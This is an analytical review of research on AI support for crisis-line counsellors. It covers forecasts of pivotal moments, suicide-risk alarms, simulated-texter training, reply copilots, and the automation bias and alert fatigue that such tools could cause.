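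The researchers compared the model with human ratings of 385 Reddit messages, most of which had about 80 raters. The rank correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the word list and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They then scored conversations with acutely suicidal texters. In 59,400 of these, the texter and counsellor agreed on a safety plan, and in 24,379 a supervisor decided that emergency services were needed. The researchers used a statistical test to check whether the texter's mood rose or fell steadily over each conversation. Rising trends were much more common in conversations that ended with a safety plan. Fewer than 1% of conversations had a significant falling trend, and nearly all of those ended with emergency services.

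This is reassuring evidence that the scores relate to something clinically important, but it doesn't show which replies helped. A texter who remains in despair is less likely to agree to a plan, so the texter's mood partly determines the ending. Conversations that end with emergency services may also stop before the mood has time to recover. The test is strict and could miss a conversation in which the texter's mood dips before it improves.

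The model scores every message, so a trainer could look for the sharpest fall. In the Cornell study, falls in mood were less informative about counsellors than downturns, but the study used a general sentiment model, and one designed for crisis messages might do better. Tripodi and colleagues intend their model for analysis that could improve training, but they had not yet validated it on real crisis messages or tested it for bias between demographic groups.

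### Practice with simulated texters

Unlike these studies, several recent ones gave counsellors something to learn from by using AI to play the person in distress and to comment on the counsellor's replies.

The largest study, ReflexAI's *Increased Practice Simulations and Feedback Results in Stronger 988 Counselor Performance* (2025), is also the hardest to interpret. It covers 174 counsellors and 41,993 conversations at a 988 centre in Washington State. Counsellors who completed at least eight simulations received the top overall rating in 17% more conversations than those who completed fewer than four. The counsellors were not randomly assigned, so the more motivated ones may have practised more. ReflexAI also sells the simulator and used its own models to grade the conversations.

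*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 94 novices. Each had a ten-minute text chat with a simulated patient, then 20 minutes of practice with another, then a final ten-minute chat with a third. During the practice, half received AI feedback on each reply, with a suggested alternative where the reply needed work. The share of replies that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points in the group that only practised and rose by 5.4 points in the feedback group, though that rise could be chance. The 15-point difference between the groups is good evidence that the feedback mattered. The feedback group also improved at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said, but not significantly more than the other group.

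Practice alone may have done some harm, since that group became more confident in its listening skills while its empathy declined. However, the study had no group without AI, did not cover suicidal thoughts, and measured skills only minutes after the practice. The software that graded the replies was also trained mainly on the same expert comments as the feedback model, so the test may have favoured people who had picked up that model's biases.

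Other work is at an earlier stage. *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals* (Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on safety planning, and *Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training* (Haber, Levi-Belz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI feedback is valid. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, physicians in Germany learned which communication techniques they had underused. Veeva's *The use of voice based AI in 988 crisis counseling* describes a randomised trial that will test LyssnCrisis, an AI tool that gives call-takers feedback on how they assess suicide risk, with about 50 call-takers at a US crisis call centre. Clinical Trials Finder lists the trial as recruiting.

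None of these studies reports using a forecast to choose which moments counsellors should review. The closest is *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026), a five-week trial with 25 psychotherapy students. After each spoken practice session, the software randomly assigned one of four exercises: reflecting on the whole session or on selected replies, with or without AI feedback. Students rated selected replies with feedback the most useful, at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for the whole session without feedback. Yet their strong use of questions declined in the next session, so an exercise that students find useful may not improve their skills.

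The software selected replies by the feedback model's scores for counselling skills, without estimating their effect on the outcome. A similar trial could have some volunteers review downturns in their conversations and others review random moments from the same conversations. Researchers would also have to explain to volunteers how the moments were chosen. Ten of the 15 students who reflected on selected replies without feedback didn't understand why the software had picked them, and seven wanted to choose for themselves. A volunteer who believes a reply was right will want a better reason to reconsider it than a rise in a forecast.

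## Turning a score into a flag, and how it differs from a suicide-risk alarm

A trainer reviewing old conversations can look at as many moments as time allows. But a live flag interrupts someone, so a service has to decide how high a pivotal score must be to trigger one.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenths of moments to test the score, and did not propose a cut-off for flagging. Flagging the top tenth is still a reasonable start, because most of the evidence concerns those moments. The software can't rank the moments of a conversation that is still going on, so it would need a fixed cut-off, such as the score that a tenth of moments exceeded in the service's own recent conversations. A cut-off taken from the Cornell sample would probably be wrong for live use, because half of those conversations ended in disengagement. The service would also have to recalculate the cut-off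 after any change to the simulator, the forecaster or their settings.

### How many flags?

The conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied in 2026 averaged 28 messages over 45 minutes. If half the messages come from the texter, there are 14 moments to score, and a top-tenth cut raises about 1.4 flags per conversation. A supervisor watching twenty conversations would get 28 flags every 45 minutes, or one every 96 seconds. Stricter cuts reduce the load in proportion:

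| Moments flagged | Flags per conversation | Flags per hour for a counsellor with two conversations | Flags per hour for a supervisor with twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 37 |
| Top 5% | 0.7 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Top 2% | 0.28 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Top 1% | 0.14 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Flagging the top tenth of scores looks manageable for a counsellor, who would see a flag about every 16 minutes, but it would overwhelm a supervisor. A flag is useful only until the counsellor replies, which took 102 seconds on average at high-scoring moments. If flags arrive independently of one another, about two thirds of them would reach the supervisor while another was still open. The supervisor also has to read the conversation before giving advice. Halfway through an average conversation, reading the roughly 300 words so far would take about 77 seconds, leaving 25 seconds to advise.

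A supervisor would therefore need a stricter cut, perhaps the top 1% or 2%. But Nguyen and colleagues' tests of response time and trajectory change used the top 10%, so they don't show how much better the top 1% would be. The sampling error from using only ten replies may also matter more at a very strict cut.

High scores can also come in runs. In the Reddit thread about office air conditioning, a cut-off of .03 would raise four flags in a row. Software that hid repeated flags would spare the user three interruptions, but it would also hide the second flag, which had by far the highest score.

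Developers of risk alarms have another way to choose a cut-off, which is to weigh the two kinds of error. For *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, a paper on crisis messages at the telehealth company Cerebral, six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists said how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussion, the group settled on 20. If p is the probability of a crisis, an alarm is then worth raising when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. (The deployed system used an even lower cut-off of 1%.)

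This calculation doesn't work for a pivotal score, which is a variance, not the probability that a moment matters. Nobody has labelled pivotal moments either, so a service couldn't count the ones it had missed. For now, it would have to set the cut-off by how many flags its staff can handle.

### Why a message about a plan can score low

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the pivotal score doesn't necessarily correspond to severity. The low-scoring messages in the 2025 paper include one from a texter who has been planning "this" for at least a week, one describing a physical attack, and one about chest pain.

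The message about a plan probably scored low because counsellors handle such disclosures in much the same way. If all ten simulated replies ask about safety, the forecasts after them will be close together and the score will be low, even though the reply matters a great deal. The score doesn't account for the chance that a real counsellor who is busy with another chat will forget to ask about the plan.

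Another reason is that the forecaster predicts whether the texter will leave, and someone with a suicide plan may be quite willing to keep talking. All ten forecasts could then be near .10, so a person in serious danger would get a pivotal score close to zero. The score can also be low because every ordinary reply seems likely to fail, as may have happened with the texter who had "already tried everything".

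A top-tenth cut also leaves 90% of moments unflagged however many texters are in danger. If flags fell at random, regardless of suicide risk, about 23% of conversations with 14 scored moments would have no flag. Crisis Text Line has roughly 1,000 conversations a day that involve thoughts of suicide, and about 235 of them would have no flag. With a top-1% cut, about 890 would have none. Nobody should read an unflagged moment as safe, and the software should show nothing there rather than a reassuring label such as "low".

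### What risk alarms catch and miss

A suicide-risk alarm uses a classifier to estimate, from the conversation so far, the probability that the texter is in danger. This estimate doesn't depend on what the counsellor writes next, so the alarm needs no simulated replies.

*Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple model on 3,309 chats from Sahar, the Israeli chatline. All the chats involved suicide risk, and in 312 of them the volunteer and an on-call supervisor had judged that an attempt was likely within hours or days and had brought in the police or the online child protection bureau. The model counts phrases in 38 categories, such as loneliness, impulsivity and suicide plans, and uses the counts to predict which chats were among the 312.

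Its AUC was 68.8%, meaning the model would rate a randomly chosen imminent chat as riskier than a randomly chosen other chat 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 49.2% of imminent chats (its recall), and 46.7% of its alarms were correct (its precision). At these rates, across all 3,309 chats, it would catch about 154 imminent chats, miss 158 and raise 175 false alarms.

These counts assume that the test chats had the same mix as the whole dataset, in which 9.4% were imminent. Levi-Belz and colleagues repeated the imminent chats during training, but they don't state the mix in the test. Their three figures fit a 9.4% share poorly, because a model that caught 49.2% of imminent chats and raised alarms on only 5.8% of the others would normally have an AUC of at least 71.7%. The figures would fit better if about 30% of the test chats were imminent. In that case, assuming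 the model's ratings follow bell curves, it would raise roughly 700 false alarms across the full dataset instead of 175, and fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. With either mix, the model would miss about half of the imminent chats.

The best sign of imminent risk was language about a specific plan and the intent to carry it out. A risk alarm should therefore catch a message like the one about planning something for a week, even though its pivotal score was low. The researchers caution that the model may partly have learned the service's own escalation rules, because volunteers at Sahar usually refer disclosures of a plan or intent to the supervisor. The model could still help if a volunteer overlooked a disclosure, but it would be less useful for finding people who only hint.

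Other models have done better on easier tasks. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model based on RoBERTa that classified conversations from SafeUT, a text service in the western United States staffed by clinical social workers. The model had an AUC of 90.4%, a recall of 62.0% and a precision of 59.5%. Counsellors had rated 14.7% of the conversations as moderate risk or above. In 1,000 such conversations, the model would find about 91 of the 147 rated at that level, miss 56 and raise about 61 false alarms. Most of the other conversations were low risk, so the higher-risk ones should have been easier to tell apart from them than one group of suicidal chats from another.

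In some of these cases, the counsellor may have been wrong rather than the model. Four reviewers reread the 32 conversations the model had missed and decided that 15 were lower risk after all. They also reread 33 false alarms. The paper's table shows that they considered 13 of these higher risk, but its text implies about 20. They reread only conversations on which the model and the counsellor disagreed, so we can't tell how often both were wrong.

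The most promising recent result comes from *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), in which Ma, El Hachem and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on transcripts of phone calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline. A call counted as high risk if the operator had recorded suicidal thoughts involving a method, an intent to act or a plan. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that worked from English translations, found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test and raised six false alarms among the other 42 calls.

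With only 18 high-risk calls, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 97%. The mix of calls also matters, since 30% were high risk. If the model had the same error rates on the Sahar chats, it would find about 277 of the 312 imminent ones and miss 35, but raise 428 false alarms. That would be far fewer misses, but most alarms would still be false. The real figures would probably be worse, because the Sahar task is harder.

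Accuracy is as misleading for alarms as for forecasts of disengagement. Before fine-tuning, one of Ma and colleagues' models labelled every call as not high risk and was still 70% accurate. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, a study of krisenchat, a German text service for young people. They picked 25 cases from each of four risk levels and judged the model mainly by the average of its recall and its specificity, the share of negative cases it correctly does not flag. This average doesn't depend on how common each risk level is, but a service would still need to know how common each level is in its own conversations to estimate how many alarms to expect.

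An alarm developed at one service may also work poorly at another. At Sahar, language about depression was more typical of the less urgent chats. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, found the reverse at Crisis Text Line, where mentions of depressed mood were among the signs that a conversation would end with emergency services. The two studies used different models and definitions, so they don't necessarily conflict, but a service couldn't simply borrow another's list of warning signs.

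### Alarms in live use

Most of this evidence comes from past conversations. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, an overview from August 2026, concludes that existing work doesn't prove that crisis-chat classifiers are ready for real-time decisions in services for adolescents. It adds that many studies use labels that are unstable or combine suicidal thoughts, intent and behaviour.

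The Cerebral system is one of the few that ran live. In October 2022, it screened 102,471 messages from patients, about 0.5% of which were crises. A filter removed messages that contained none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. A classifier then assessed the rest, and specialists reviewed every alert. About two thirds of the alerts were correct. The developers examined 17 missed crises, but the true number may be higher, because a table in their paper lists 28 crises among the messages the filter removed.

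Among non-crisis messages that passed the filter, the classifier raised false alarms on 88% in an earlier test but only 3% in live use. The developers had drawn many of the test messages from the week before a patient's crisis, when even ordinary messages can sound alarming. A service that relied on the test might have abandoned a useful system. A test with only easy cases could instead underestimate the false-alarm rate.

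A suicide-risk alarm is still useful after the counsellor has replied, unlike a flag for a pivotal moment. Glasner, Michero and Stewart's *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) examines alerts from a wellness chatbot that passed people at risk to human clinicians. In the study's second phase, 172 of 650 participants triggered 284 alerts over 30 days. Only 50 of the alerts came from a language model that checked, after each session, what people had written or said to the chatbot. Clinicians began trying to make contact after 11.5 minutes on average. That may be soon enough to help someone at risk, but a flag for a pivotal moment would have stopped being useful about ten minutes earlier. Even so, the clinicians reached only 42% of the people who had triggered an alert. A crisis service has an advantage because its counsellor is already talking to the texter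 when the alarm appears.

### Four combinations of risk and pivotal score

The two measures are different, so a moment can be high on both, low on both, or high on only one. The examples below paraphrase messages from the 2025 paper. The pivotal scores are the researchers' own, but the risk levels are only an interpretation of each message, since nobody assessed these texters' risk for the study.

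| | High pivotal score | Low pivotal score |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | A parent doesn't want to leave their children but sometimes wants to die. The counsellor needs to ask about safety now, choose the words carefully and bring in a supervisor. | A texter has been planning "this" for at least a week. The counsellor needs to follow the safety protocol at once and bring in a supervisor. |
| Low risk | A texter wanted to listen to music but can't find the motivation. The counsellor needs time to think about the reply. | A texter says thank you and feels much better. The counsellor needs to check that the texter is safe and close the conversation properly. |

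A service that used only pivotal flags would be most likely to fail a texter who has a suicide plan. The counsellor already has a standard question to ask, so the main danger is delay or distraction, and a risk alarm is the right tool for both. If the score is low because no ordinary reply seems to help, better wording may not be enough, and a supervisor could take over the conversation or, as a last resort, contact emergency services.

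The texter who can't find the motivation for music needs a thoughtful reply. Treating a pivotal flag as a sign of danger could lead the counsellor to escalate the conversation instead. Some texters already fear that a crisis service will call the police, and an unnecessary escalation could drive them away. The flag and the alarm should therefore look different and use different words. "Take care with this reply" would suit a flag, while an alarm should prompt the counsellor to assess safety.

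Both notices may appear at once, as they might for the parent. The counsellor should then use the alarm to decide what to ask, and the flag only to decide how carefully to phrase it. Otherwise, they might put off asking about suicide for fear of losing the texter.

Combining the two measures into one priority score could mislead a supervisor with twenty conversations on screen. Multiplying them would be dangerous, because the texter with a plan would drop to the bottom of the list. Adding them would be less extreme, but the supervisor couldn't tell from the total whether a texter was in danger or a counsellor was facing a difficult reply. Training the forecaster to predict suicide risk instead of disengagement wouldn't solve the problem either. The pivotal score would then measure how much the choice of reply changes the forecast risk, so it would still be low for someone whose risk was high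 after every simulated reply.

Nobody has published figures on how often the two measures disagree in the same conversations. A service could find out by scoring past conversations in which a supervisor contacted emergency services and counting how many had no pivotal flag before that decision. It could do the same with risk alarms to see which of these texters both tools would have missed.

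## How live AI help affects counsellors' judgement

No published study appears to have shown pivotal-moment flags to working counsellors. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a flag could prompt a counsellor to take particular care, or a supervisor to step in, but they tested neither use. In the 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, neither counsellors nor texters received any signal of a downturn during or after the conversation.

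The closest evidence comes from tools that do something other than flag turning points, and each result applies only partly to flags. Two crisis services have offered counsellors suggested replies during live chats, a German project gave email counsellors analyses of their cases, and Cornell researchers showed forecasts to people in online arguments. Medical researchers have also studied how clinicians react when AI advice is wrong.

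### Help that came at the wrong moment

*Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of live suggestions for counsellors at the Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention. When a counsellor pressed a button, the software searched 3,816 past chats that help-seekers had rated positively. It then showed what counsellors had written in the five most similar situations, with the three messages that came before each reply. The researchers switched off copying and pasting so that counsellors would put the suggestions into their own words.

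The trial was too small to support firm conclusions. The researchers had planned for 74 counsellors but got 48, 27 with the tool and 21 without it. After each shift, counsellors rated from 1 to 10 how well they had been able to handle difficult situations. The average was 7.54 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). Even if every questionnaire is treated as independent, the true average with the tool could plausibly be anywhere from a full point lower to a quarter of a point higher. The abstract mentions 188 rated shifts, but that is the number of times counsellors used the tool, and the text reports 167 completed questionnaires.

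How counsellors used the tool is more informative than their ratings of it. Two of the researchers examined 180 uses and excluded those at the very beginning or end of a chat, which left 152. Only 64 came at a suitable time. In the other 88, the counsellor had already replied, had asked the tool twice without any change in the conversation, or had asked while the help-seeker was still sending messages. The tool returned something usable in 53 of the 64, and counsellors adopted all or part of a suggestion in 36 of those.

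The suggestions were therefore often good, but counsellors mostly asked for them at the wrong time. Salmi and colleagues think some counsellors were testing the tool or did not yet trust it. They propose that the software could offer help unasked when a counsellor has been inactive for a while. A pivotal score might be a better trigger than a timer, because an inactive counsellor may be busy in another chat. But if a texter sends three messages in a row, the score may change with each one, and a flag could appear and vanish before the counsellor has read them all.

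### Whole drafts or small nudges

The Vandrevala Foundation's WhatsApp helpline in India uses a copilot that writes complete replies. Counsellors can ask for a draft at any point, then send, edit or discard it. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) report in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* that the helpline introduced the copilot in March 2025 and gave it to more than 200 counsellors. It has since supported over a million messages.

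Counsellors who use the copilot like it. Of 56 who answered a survey, 98.2% found it helpful, 80.4% said it made them more efficient, and 78.6% said it reduced their stress. However, the survey covered only people who had used it for at least a month, so it left out anyone who tried it and gave up. The researchers also interviewed 20 counsellors, including some who had never used it, and just over half of these worried about losing skill. One volunteer feared being unprepared for phone calls, where there would be no drafts. (The count is generous, because the researchers included an interviewee if any one of three coders found the concern in the transcript. By the same rule, 85% of interviewees described gaining skill.)

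The edits show where counsellors disagreed with the copilot. The researchers used a language model to classify the changes in 27,778 drafts that counsellors had edited substantially. Counsellors removed a question from 55% of these drafts and reworded a question in 26%. Some counsellors whom the researchers observed at work cut early questions so that the client could lead. Counsellors also removed expressions of empathy from 33% of the edited drafts and added them to only 7%, although survey respondents mentioned empathetic phrasing more often than any other benefit. They seem to have wanted help with expressing empathy, but less empathy than the copilot supplied.

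It's harder to say how often counsellors sent a draft unchanged. Pham and colleagues report that 70.5% of messages had no substantial edits. But 70.5% is also the share of all messages that they excluded, and those included rejected drafts, so the true figure may be lower.

Counsellors disagreed about whether the copilot helped keep clients physically safe. Only 9 of the 20 with less than six months' experience thought so, compared with 29 of the 36 more experienced counsellors. One newcomer said that in a high-risk case they would concentrate on the client and could write a better reply themselves than they would get by waiting for a draft. A counsellor with more than three years' experience, who often had three chats open, valued the reminders of extra safety checks. The groups are small, but the gap between them is probably not due to chance. It suggests that inexperienced volunteers may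 not be the ones who value live help most, since a volunteer already concentrating on one difficult chat may find any addition to the screen distracting.

Pham and colleagues did not measure client outcomes. They cite earlier work at the helpline in which the copilot improved counselling quality on 23 measures, but conclude that acceptance by counsellors is not enough to show that clients benefit. They also question the design, because counsellors whose job becomes approving finished drafts may gradually stop engaging with the person, which defeats the purpose of having a human there. They suggest smaller forms of help, such as a single empathetic phrase, a safety flag or a limit on drafts per conversation, but admit that these may save less time.

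*Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same helpline, used a language model to search 75,777 conversations conducted without AI help, before the helpline widely adopted the copilot. In 1,157 of them (1.5%), the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI. The rate rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Of these clients, 250 said they wanted a human and two said they would prefer an AI.

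Most counsellors answered the suspicion with reassurance, after which 55% of clients became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. When counsellors changed the subject instead, about half of the clients kept pressing, became frustrated or left. Clients who were already inclined to believe the counsellor may have been easier to reassure, so the comparison doesn't prove that reassurance works better. But a counsellor who receives only flags can still say truthfully that a human wrote every word, which one who sends an AI draft can't. (Whether a service must tell texters about the flags is a separate question of consent and law.)

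Email counsellors in Germany also made most use of AI output that gave them ideas to consider. In *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026), 34 professional counsellors corresponded for four weeks with students who played clients. The AI system, CAIA, offered seven kinds of output beside the email thread, including summaries, a diagram of the client's relationships, hypotheses about the case and suggestions for how to proceed. Counsellors opened the suggestions and hypotheses most often. One of these two was open during about a quarter of the sessions in which they wrote a reply.

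This mildly supports using nudges rather than drafts. Counsellors kept returning to the hypotheses even though their comments on them were mostly negative, perhaps because disagreeing with a hypothesis still made them think about the case. But an email counsellor has hours to consider an idea and can leave a panel closed, while a flag appears without being requested and expires in under two minutes. The study also measured acceptance, not whether the counselling improved.

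### Do warnings make people more careful?

The main purpose of a flag is to make counsellors take more care, and this effect has the most direct experimental support, though not from studies of counsellors. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) describes ConvoWizard, a browser extension for Reddit's Change My View forum. When someone began a reply, the CRAFT model estimated the risk that the discussion would turn uncivil, and the extension displayed a red warning if the estimate was above 0.55. It also rescored the draft every five seconds and showed whether the new wording raised or lowered the risk.

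Everyone had the full tool for a month, and then a two-month experiment began. The software showed its messages in a random selection of discussions and hid them in the rest. Only 14 people finished this phase. The researchers compared 334 pairs of replies, each pair from the same person at a similar level of risk.

In risky discussions, people spent an average of 189.5 seconds on a reply when they saw a warning and 174.2 seconds when they did not, a 9% increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. Their replies were not significantly longer, but with a warning, 20.4% of their sentences were questions, up from 15.3% without one. One participant went back and read the whole thread after a warning, and another said the tool was a reminder to consider tone, which they didn't usually think about.

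However, people also spent longer on replies in calm discussions when the tool was visible (133.4 seconds against 124.3). This 7% difference was not statistically significant, but it was nearly as large, proportionally, as the difference in risky discussions. Some of the extra care may therefore have come from simply having a tool on the screen. The same could happen on a crisis line, which is another reason to compare real flags with flags at random moments.

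The live score for drafts may itself have affected what people wrote. In calm discussions, the estimated risk of a draft tended to fall as people wrote, with or without ConvoWizard. In risky ones, it tended to fall slightly with ConvoWizard visible and to rise slightly without it. But participants could see this estimate, and one kept rewording a reply until the orange colour disappeared. They may have learned to lower the score, and the researchers did not test whether the discussions stayed more civil afterwards. A crisis counsellor with a live score might likewise soften or drop a question about suicide because the forecaster associates it with texters leaving. Showing a flag before the counsellor starts writing, without scoring the draft, avoids this problem.

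Counsellors probably have less room than people arguing on Reddit to become more careful. They are trained, they are trying to help, and they already take a little longer over high-scoring moments. A flag would help most when the counsellor had overlooked something, perhaps because they were also handling another chat. The Indian interviews suggest this happens. One counsellor had missed that a client's husband was absent, and said that noticing it in the copilot's draft changed their whole perspective. A flag wouldn't have supplied that detail, but it might have made the counsellor reread the message.

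### What a pause costs the texter

When counsellors take extra care, texters wait longer for replies. Slow replies help predict disengagement at Crisis Text Line, as an earlier section described, although nobody has shown how much of this link is causal. Shah and colleagues also found that slow replies made up 8.5% of the apparent triggers for suspecting an AI, compared with 17.9% for unanswered questions and 14.6% for repetitive replies.

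No study has measured how much a flag would delay counsellors' replies. In the Dutch trial, counsellors replied in 43.8 seconds on average in chats where they used the tool and 47.3 seconds in others, but the difference was not significant. Counsellors also chose when to use the tool, so the comparison was not randomised and is only weak evidence that the tool does not slow replies. Some respondents to the Indian survey complained that editing a draft caused delays.

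If a flag slowed counsellors as much as ConvoWizard slowed its users, a 102-second reply would take about nine seconds longer. Suppose 28% of texters leave during a 45-minute conversation and the risk is spread evenly over that time, at about 0.7% per minute. On this rough estimate, nine extra seconds would raise a texter's chance of leaving by about 0.1 percentage points, and a two-minute consultation with a supervisor would raise it by about 1.5 points.

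The real risk is probably higher while a texter waits for an answer. If it were ten times higher, the short pause would mean a loss of about one point and the consultation a loss of about 14. A flag that improves replies even slightly could make up for the short pause, but the consultation would have to improve the reply a great deal. These figures are illustrative and leave out the texter in the counsellor's other chat, who also waits longer.

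A counsellor could send a brief message saying they are thinking about what the texter said. This would fill the silence, but it would also be the counsellor's reply at a moment when the reply is supposed to matter most. If the message were a stock phrase, it could seem impersonal, which is another of the triggers that Shah and colleagues found.

### When the advice is wrong, and when there is none

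Automation bias can lead a professional to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software gave no prompt (an error of omission), according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

The clearest figures on errors of commission come from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

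| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. The researchers invented the AI product and chose its error rate, so the figures show how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI and can't be applied directly to practice.

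Other medical research has similar findings. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect advice made them worse than they were without advice. In a randomised trial cited in the psychology paper, physicians also followed a language model's wrong diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports a sign of overreliance. Its setting is closer to crisis work, because physicians received the suggestions while they were still questioning the patient.

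A trial in real clinics was more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians received a chatbot's assessment and others did not. The researchers could not tell from the physicians' notes which group had received it, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot, but an overall comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

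An error of commission, where a counsellor believes a false flag, would usually be mild. The counsellor would take unnecessary care over a routine reply, unless they mistook the flag for a risk alarm.

Omission is the more serious risk, and the mammography study did not test it, since every image came with a suggestion. A hypothetical example shows how omission could cancel the benefit of flags. Suppose a counsellor working alone notices 80% of the moments that need special care. The service then introduces flags that catch half of these moments, and the counsellor takes care at every flagged one. If the counsellor stays as attentive as before, they still notice 80% of the unflagged half, and the total rises to 90%. But if they relax when no flag appears and notice only 60% of the unflagged half, the total falls back to 80%, the same as without flags. If they notice less than 60%, they catch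 fewer moments than they did alone.

If flags catch a share r of these moments and the counsellor notices a share a′ of the rest, the total share caught is r + (1 − r)a′. For disclosures of suicidal danger, r may be close to zero, because a message about a plan can have a low pivotal score. The total is then close to a′, so the flags would barely make up for any loss of the counsellor's attention.

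Counsellors may also find it unusually hard to question the flags. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI when its output is difficult to check, and explaining the output doesn't reliably reduce this. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but a counsellor who rereads a texter's message still can't find out how the texter would have reacted to other replies. Even if the texter left after a moment the software hadn't flagged, that wouldn't prove the software had missed a turning point.

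### Losing or learning the skill of noticing

A copilot that suggests replies can weaken a counsellor's ability to write them. A flag leaves the writing to the counsellor but does part of the work of noticing which messages matter. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) suggest that a counsellor who has trouble recognising when a conversation is getting worse might find it hard to learn from experience. Flags could teach such a counsellor what to look for, or remove the need to learn it.

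Some evidence from outside crisis counselling suggests that skills can decline in this way. Pham and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study that linked endoscopists' routine use of AI with a decline in their performance without it. Other changes over the same period could explain that decline, and spotting a growth on a screen is a different task from reading a distressed person's message. In crisis counselling, the evidence consists of counsellors' self-reports. Newer users of the Indian copilot were somewhat more likely than experienced ones to say that it had improved their skills. Average ratings fell from 3.90 out of 5 among the newest users to 3.57 among the most experienced.

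Counsellors' self-ratings are a poor guide to their skill. In the training trial by Louie and colleagues, novices who practised without feedback became more confident while their empathy declined. To find out whether flags improve counsellors' ability to spot difficult moments or replace it, researchers would have to remove the flags after some months and test counsellors without them. The ConvoWizard experiment could not detect such a change because each participant kept switching between having the tool and not having it.

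### Worry

No study has tested whether flags make counsellors anxious. Most users of the Indian copilot said it reduced their stress, but flags probably wouldn't have the same effect. One counsellor explained that the copilot gave them a moment to think and eased some of the emotional load. A flag signals that the next message matters but doesn't help the counsellor write it.

Flags could also change how counsellors feel after a shift. In two hours, a counsellor handling two chats at a time might have about five conversations, and one or two would end with the texter leaving. If flags marked the top tenth of moments, most conversations would contain at least one. In a typical shift, a counsellor would therefore have about one conversation in which they saw a flag and replied as well as they could, but the texter left anyway. Some would conclude that they had failed at the decisive moment,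 although the texter might have left whatever they wrote.

The wording of the flag may reduce this effect. ConvoWizard's developers tested several versions of their messages and removed anything that seemed to assign blame or tell people what to post, leaving only descriptions of the tension in the conversation. That approach seems sensible for crisis work, but nobody has compared how counsellors respond to different wordings.

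### Flags that counsellors stop reading

Counsellors could also ignore the flags rather than rely on them too heavily. If the system flagged the top tenth of messages, a supervisor watching twenty conversations would see so many flags that they could hardly avoid ignoring them. A counsellor would see far fewer, but might still lose interest if most of them seemed unnecessary.

The closest evidence comes from users of ConvoWizard, most of whom found false alarms common, while only 34.1% said the same of missed tension. One complained that the tool seemed to find tension everywhere. Another stopped paying much attention because the assessment of their draft kept changing, and thought they had probably missed useful warnings because of this. A pivotal score based on only ten simulated replies could be similarly unstable, so that one message is flagged and a very similar one is not.

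Still, 77.1% of participants found the warnings at least somewhat useful, so frequent false alarms didn't make most of them give up within a month. They were volunteers with an interest in civil discussion, and none was replying to a person in crisis. There seems to be no trial of alert fatigue in crisis counselling, so it is unknown how long counsellors would keep reading imperfect flags.

Experienced counsellors may be the first to stop heeding the flags. Kim and colleagues found that people who practised forecasting online arguments learned to avoid false alarms, so a counsellor who has handled hundreds of conversations might well see that a flagged moment is likely to pass. Ignoring that flag could be good judgement, but it becomes a problem if the counsellor also dismisses the next one, which they would have taken seriously if it had been the only flag.

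Visible mistakes can drive people away faster than frequent interruptions. CAIA's relationship diagram sometimes gave people the wrong roles or showed the same institution twice, and it received 14 negative comments and one positive. Counsellors opened it less as their cases went on. Mistakes in flagging turning points are much harder to see, so counsellors might judge a system more by first impressions than by its accuracy. They might keep trusting a poor system, or abandon a good one because a few flags felt wrong.

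## Who sees a flag, who acts on it, and how to test it before use

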